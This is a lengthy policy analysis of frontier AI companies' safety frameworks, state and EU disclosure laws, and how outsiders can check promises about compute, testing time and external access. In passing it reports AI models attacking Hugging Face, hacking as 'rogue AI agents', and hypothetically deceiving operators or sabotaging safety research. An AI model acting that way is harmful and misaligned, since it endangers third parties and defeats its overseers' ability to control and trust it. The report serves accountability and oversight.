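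The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision. So when OpenAI says the group "reviewed" a model, the group may have recommended against what the company then did. Version 2 commits OpenAI to publishing its reasons for a major deployment, but not to publishing the group's recommendation.

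Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to a rival's release. For example, if another company releases a model with High biological ability and almost no protection against misuse, people can misuse that model instead, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model and judge that its own change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the same conditions.

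Outsiders can easily check only one of these conditions, the public acknowledgement. OpenAI would break its promise if it weakened its safeguards because of a rival and said nothing. But rivals' models can also affect an ordinary decision about whether safeguards are good enough, because one factor the Safety Advisory Group considers is the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have deployed. The passage about baseline risk doesn't require an announcement.

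Since 28 May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has applied alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI (2026)). The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. But the newer document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, so the Preparedness Framework contains more of OpenAI's promises about models still in training.

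On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated to 2023. OpenAI said the new version would bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment", but gave no publication date. Until the new version appeared, the April 2025 version still applied, along with any stricter practices OpenAI had announced separately.

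### What OpenAI promised about training

According to the news site Infobae, Altman wrote on X on 14 September 2026 that responsible scaling policies and preparedness frameworks had been good for their time, but covered the deployment of finished models and not what happened during development. He also said that OpenAI now writes explicit safety cases before each reinforcement learning run that it expects to increase capabilities greatly.

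Altman's account of the history is only partly right. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests throughout training and had a rule for stopping development. In 2025, OpenAI replaced the fixed testing interval with one that left more to its own judgement. Altman's description fits the 2025 version better, since most of the duties in that version apply at deployment. Its Critical level also covers development, however.

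A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and defines it in terms of deploying a system in a given context. OpenAI wants to use safety cases earlier, before a training run, which is harder because the argument has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet and is meant to have abilities the current one lacks.

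On 29 September, two weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in which it called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express. It said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, and that it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. The guidelines did not cover internal deployment or release. Altman had described safety cases as something the company already did, but in the guidelines OpenAI described them as a goal. Both can be true if OpenAI already writes such documents but considers them too weak to count as full safety cases.

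The safety reviews between stages, which OpenAI announced on 18 November, cover more of a model's life cycle. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Since "may" doesn't require either step, OpenAI could move a model to the next stage without consulting either body and still keep its promise.

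OpenAI also decides which reinforcement learning runs need a safety case, and it has not promised to publish the safety cases or the review results. Outsiders could check much more if it published the date of each safety case, the names of those who approved it and the finding that would have stopped the run.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could follow its own safety rules for them. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be, with stricter rules for security and deployment at each higher level. The pledge could therefore take effect during training, and Anthropic planned to test its models every time effective compute grew fourfold.

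Even in this version, Anthropic wrote that it could imagine loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, of October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, and it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, adds that high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

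Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge in its old form. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy centers on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out Anthropic's plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

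Suppose Anthropic has a model whose abilities call for better protection against theft than the company can provide. The 2023 policy required it to pause. Under version 3.0, whether it must pause also depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. To show a breach of the old pledge, a critic needed evidence about the model and its safeguards. Now the critic also has to show that Anthropic had a significant lead, which is hard to establish when the leading companies all have unreleased models.

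In November 2026, Anthropic decided to postpone its next pre-training run, nine months after dropping its 2023 pledge. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down, but not that the pledge was still in effect.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets lower alert thresholds to warn the company before a model reaches one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a corporate body such as the AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The third version of the framework, from September 2025, requires a safety case review before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level. It also extends these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In the February 2025 version, Google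 wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That condition is much vaguer than OpenAI's clause on rivals, because Google didn't say how many others would have to act and didn't promise to announce a change.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, its risk is "high" and Meta won't release it until it has reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, the risk is "critical" and Meta stops development. This is a clear rule for models in training, but once a rival's model can enable the same attack, Meta can argue that its own no longer "uniquely" does so. Meta's own leaders assess the risk. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it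 referred to an updated and renamed document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so anyone judging a later Muse announcement should start with that version.

xAI launched a model before it had a finished safety framework. Like the other signatories in Seoul, it had promised to publish one by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. On 10 February it published a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development, and said it would release a revised version within three months. That promise could be checked against a deadline of 10 May, and *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (TechCrunch, 2025) reported that the date passed without a new version. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a finished framework only on 20 August, more than three months late. Because xAI had no finished framework in July, the launch of Grok 4 could not violate one, but the company had already broken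 its promises to write it.

The August framework did contain some numbers. For example, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered dishonestly less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can run this test on a released model, so the promise is unusually easy to check. But it is also weak, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

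### Promises that companies made together

Some promises appear only outside companies' own frameworks. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test major new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to publish reports on their new models' abilities and limits, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Most of these commitments applied at release, but the commitment to protect weights applies as soon as a model has weights worth stealing.

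These commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. They did not say who would decide whether the testing was adequate, or what result would prevent a release. A company could find a serious problem in testing and still release the model without breaking the commitment on testing.

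The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, went further. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

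This is a real promise about training, but it is conditional on thresholds that each company sets for itself. If a company sets none, or sets them too high for any model to reach, the promise never takes effect. That is why the commitment to publish a framework by the Paris summit was especially important, and why xAI's delay mattered.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The reported terms cover how a company supervises itself and set no test that a model must pass before release.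 Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised to admit embedded evaluators.

Comparing companies requires knowing which promises each one signed. xAI was not one of the seven companies that signed in 2023, but it signed in Seoul and again in 2026. The Seoul promise is the more useful one to check for Grok 5 because it includes a condition for stopping.

### The argument over revision

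Critics of these documents argue that companies loosen their rules when the rules become a burden. Some of the timing supports this. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model, so that it no longer required preventing theft by sophisticated insiders. The Decoder noted that OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge when competition was much fiercer than in 2023.

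Developers answer that they wrote the first rules before anybody knew much about the models those rules would govern. They did warn that the rules would change. METR's early comparison of three companies' policies found that the policies allowed for updates as developers came to understand the risks better. Some revisions plainly fit this explanation. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework called for scoring models a second time after staff had added safeguards. A model that refuses every question will do badly on such a test, but its score doesn't show whether a determined user could get round the refusals. In version 2, OpenAI called this method flawed and switched to testing each safeguard directly.

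The old rules were not always strict, either. The Effective Altruism Forum post praised the idea of OpenAI's 2023 framework but called its danger levels too high and expressed hope that the company would lower them. Revisions can also make more work for the developer. OpenAI's changes of August 2026 added duties during training, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described how the changes use computing resources and slow training.

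Ignorance is a much less convincing defence for the clauses about competitors. Companies already knew in 2023 that they had rivals who might be less careful, but they now have more to lose by stopping alone. A serious argument for the newer position is that if a careful company pauses while a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer. But that was also a reason to doubt the original pledge, which won Anthropic a good deal of praise while it lasted. Someone deciding how far to trust a new pledge should ask what the company would lose by keeping it, and whether it has ever accepted such a loss.

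At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the safety framework and makes a recommendation, and then the leadership decides, as it does for a model. The board can reverse the decision. So the executives who want to release a model can usually also change the conditions for releasing it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but it hasn't promised to keep it unchanged while a model is in training.

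## What the law requires developers to disclose before release

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company that broke its own rules risked little more than embarrassment. The European Union and California have since made some disclosures compulsory, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the public that it has started training a model. Most of the disclosures they require before release are confidential, so EU or California officials may know much more about an announced model than the public does.

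### When the duties begin

Lawmakers identify frontier models mainly by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

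Suppose a company plans a training run of 5×10²⁶ operations, spread evenly over 90 days. That is about 5.6×10²⁴ operations a day, so the total passes 10²⁵ on the second day and reaches 10²⁶ on day 18, with 72 days left.

The EU notice can be due before training begins. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has reserved enough chips for 5×10²⁶ operations knows before the run starts that the model will meet the condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing power in advance. If the company in the example reserved its chips 30 days before the start, the notice would be due 16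 days before training began, rather than around day 16 of training, two weeks after the model meets the condition. But Article 52 doesn't define when it "becomes known" that a model will meet the condition, and a company could argue that its plans were still uncertain.

Under California's law, by contrast, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text. In the example, that happens on the first day, but this doesn't require the company to notify the state. The law defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and because that is in the past tense, a company could argue that its unfinished model doesn't qualify until day 18. Reinforcement learning counts towards the total, so a model can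 also cross the threshold long after pre-training ends.

### What the European Commission receives

The EU notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer can also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Act doesn't require anybody to publish the notice, but the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. If an announced model is on the list, readers know that the Commission treats it as a systemic risk. They can conclude very little from a model's absence, because Article 52 gives no deadline for adding it.

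The Commission later gets a fuller account through the Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. A company that has signed the safety chapter sends a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. In some circumstances the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

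OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission likewise describes the rules as applying to companies that place models on the EU market. Yet notice may be due before training starts, when the model is not yet on the market. The most sensible reading is that a company must give early notice if it intends to sell the model in the EU. A company that plans from the outset to keep a model in-house could then argue that it need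 not notify anyone.

That argument has limits. Recital 97, another of the Act's explanatory passages, exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot may be too important to the chatbot to qualify for the exemption.

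### What California receives, and what the public sees

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These are the main disclosures that a large developer must make:

| Disclosure | Recipient | Timing | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | Continuously available; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes |
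| Transparency report on a new model, including summaries of risk assessments and the use of outside evaluators | Everyone | Before or at release | Yes, with permitted redactions |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |

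A system card can serve as the transparency report. The report is due when the company "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. A company can therefore let thousands of its employees use a model, and invite METR to test it, for months before it must publish a report. But if it gives selected customers a preview for their own work, the report appears to be due even though the public still has no access.

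The quarterly summaries cover some of this period, but officials may receive them late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Because the summaries are three months apart, a model could be used internally for that long between two of them. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't request them. A company's published framework must say how it manages internal use, but the public can't read what the company found when it applied the framework to a particular model.

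SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model breaks into another company's database and nobody is hurt, the developer probably has to report it only if the model also used deception to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. OpenAI's models caused no reported injuries when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack under this law.

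SB 53 can also apply to the announcement itself. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer would therefore take a legal risk if it falsely said, "We completed every test our framework requires before our staff began using the model." A vague claim such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do" would be almost impossible to challenge.

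Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered by the rules for large developers. Employees may do more than the penalties to make developers comply. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General, and they can report while a model is still in training.

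### New York, Illinois and the revoked federal order

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law will be in force when Anthropic begins its postponed pre-training run, if the company keeps to its January date. It doesn't apply to anything companies did or announced in 2026.

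Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework before releasing a model, which outsiders can't tell from a system card. But the models companies announced in 2026 will probably be obsolete by 2028.

The United States once required companies to report some AI training runs to the federal government, even before the runs began. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered current and planned runs that would use more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the training and the weights. The reports went to the Department of Commerce, not to the public. If the model that OpenAI announced in May 2024 was above the limit, the government should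 have received a report on it, but readers of the announcement had no way to know whether it did.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The first legal challenges

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, dated 5 February 2026, treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI launch. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required protections against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research,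 and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the protections were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

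The supposed ambiguity in OpenAI's framework matters because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, but not a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If the framework required the protections unconditionally, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't might not be a defence. If the explanation in the system card was actually a change to the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version and its reasons for the change. The company's position is strongest if the autonomy condition was part of the framework's meaning from the start. Outsiders can't tell from the system card whether it was, because OpenAI wrote the card after the framework and for this launch.

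The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no ruling, penalty or settlement over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known, so the accusation remains unproven.

At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for information about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing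 and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both grounds are much broader than SB 53 and don't depend on its narrow definition of an incident. The case concerns models during testing, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that it also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. If the state wins, companies may have to be more careful about what they say about unfinished models, whether or not those statements mention a framework. So far, the court has only the state's allegations, and they could fail.

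Other states have acted too. In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI, in a letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated. Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

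### The binding document and the voluntary one

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic is willing to make one submission for the law and "a different submission 'for real'".

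When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company believed best practice should be, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the two separate, because if every ambitious promise could lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers would advise it to make fewer.

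But it also means that breaking a promise made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy probably doesn't, by itself, violate SB 53. In the same post, Anthropic said the law ensured that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, though it did so openly. Because the pledge was in the voluntary policy, SB 53 didn't clearly require Anthropic to publish or justify the change.

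The two documents also cover different risks. According to Anthropic's summary of its commitments, updated in July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework also covered offensive cyber ability and harmful manipulation, so it is the better place to start when checking a claim about the hacking ability of an unreleased Claude model.

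OpenAI now has two frameworks. The Midas Project based its accusation on the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI has since added the Frontier Governance Framework. Anyone making the same accusation about a newer model would first have to establish which of the two OpenAI was legally required to follow.

### Proposals for duties before training

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, a year after lobbying against the law. It wanted SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and evaluate models, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors,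 but that the safeguards might still be necessary.

During 2026, Anthropic's proposals for federal law have shifted their focus from the release of models towards their training. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that in June Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to Quartz (2026), developers would publish summaries of the results and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them, and fines would depend on global revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

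In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had prepared for Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies". The figures are close to those in SB 53, but the word "imminently" makes the standard hard to meet, especially for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

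Amodei's November essay goes much further. He wrote that Anthropic had long favoured compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models. He now wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training a new frontier model or deploy it internally. Serious incidents would become public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Mathur adds that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in research on its successors. They also couldn't train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

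Before pre-training there is no model to test, so the assessment would have to judge the company's preparations, such as the protection of the weights, the monitoring system and the evidence from earlier models. Zvi supports independent audits of these assessments, but asks who would do them and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

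Other critics consider the proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled by 30 November. Democrats, whose leaders support new AI rules, take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House could still oppose a bill.

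## Checking promised computing power, testing time and outside access

Developers often support their statements about safety by promising resources, such as computing power for safety research, weeks of testing, or access for outsiders. These promises can be hard to check, even though resources can be counted and so seem easier to verify than a promise to be careful. A company can promise 20% of its computing power or "deep access" to its models without giving the details needed to measure whether it delivered.

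### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Sutskever and Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the subtitle, right after naming the team, OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it said the 20% would go towards solving superintelligence alignment over "the next four years". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

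The words "secured to date" tie the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many readers took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power overall. The difference matters because AI companies' computing power grows quickly. The table compares three readings of the 20% for a hypothetical company whose computers can do 100 units of work a year when it makes the pledge, and whose total triples every year.

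| Reading | At the start (total 100) | After one year (total 300) | After two years (total 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 units, or 20% | 20 units, or 6.7% | 20 units, or 2.2% |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly over four years | 5 units, or 5% | 5 units, or 1.7% | 5 units, or 0.6% |
| 20% of whatever the company has that year | 20 units, or 20% | 60 units, or 20% | 180 units, or 20% |

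After two years, the researchers would have received 36 times as much computing power under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. OpenAI's wording doesn't support the most generous reading, which takes 20% of a growing total, because the promise covered only what the company had "to date". Either of the other two readings fits the wording. The starting total is also uncertain, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

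Team members didn't know which reading applied, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more in between. The sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests.

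These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But they agreed on the main point and disagreed only about when the trouble began. Five said it became worse after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. Leike had also said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

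If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, a small share in the first year would not by itself have broken the promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so the team could never receive the rest.

The senators who wrote to OpenAI that summer asked whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety", as the Office of Senator Schatz put it. Their wording left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made it easier to keep. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The next day Altman described it as a commitment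 of at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduced.

The original announcement partly supports Altman's description, because OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, but to work on superintelligence. OpenAI also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work now counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target without giving any more computing power to work on superintelligence. Much of the training that makes a chatbot safer also makes it more useful, so a company has much freedom to decide what to count.

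Kahn's reporting is good evidence that OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team what the company had led people to expect. It doesn't show whether OpenAI has devoted a fifth of its 2023 computing power to safety across the company, and Altman gave no figures that would. By July 2027, when the four years end, a fifth of the 2023 total will probably be a tiny part of the computing power OpenAI uses, so the company may be able to keep the literal promise without diverting much from other work. To let outsiders check, OpenAI would have to publish the number of chip-hours in the 2023 total, the number it has used for safety since, and a list of the projects it counted.

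### Testing time

OpenAI said it spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* cites news reports that safety tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took one week. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, a later reasoning model. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

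Those figures, which suggest that testing time fell from half a year to a few days, may not measure the same thing. OpenAI said in the GPT-4o system card that more than 100 outside testers had worked with successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending about six weeks after it. A company can give outsiders ten weeks with early versions and then do its own final tests in one week, so both accounts of GPT-4o may be true. Something similar may have happened with o3. Survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, show that outside evaluators had early checkpoints of o3 as well as candidates for the final version.

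A claim about testing time is therefore incomplete without the days elapsed, the hours people worked and the version they tested. Suppose one company gives two testers three weeks with a model. At eight hours a day, five days a week, they work 240 hours in total. Another company gives 20 testers three days, for a total of 480 hours. The second company gets twice as much work, but its testers have much less time to follow up on anything odd. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into the tests.

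Automation also complicates the comparison. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing at Anthropic, launched a thousand copies of a model with one click in 2024, each instructed to hack a computer or website. Such a test can finish in an afternoon and still cover more than a person could in months. OpenAI's explanation for its shorter schedules is therefore plausible, at least for tests that software can score. But people still have to investigate surprising results, and a fixed launch date limits the time they have. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the British evaluation company Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints companies could easily persuade themselves to cut testing "a little bit short".

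Extra testing days are also of limited use if the developer changes the product afterwards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem while testing its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But AISI was unable to run proper tests on the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

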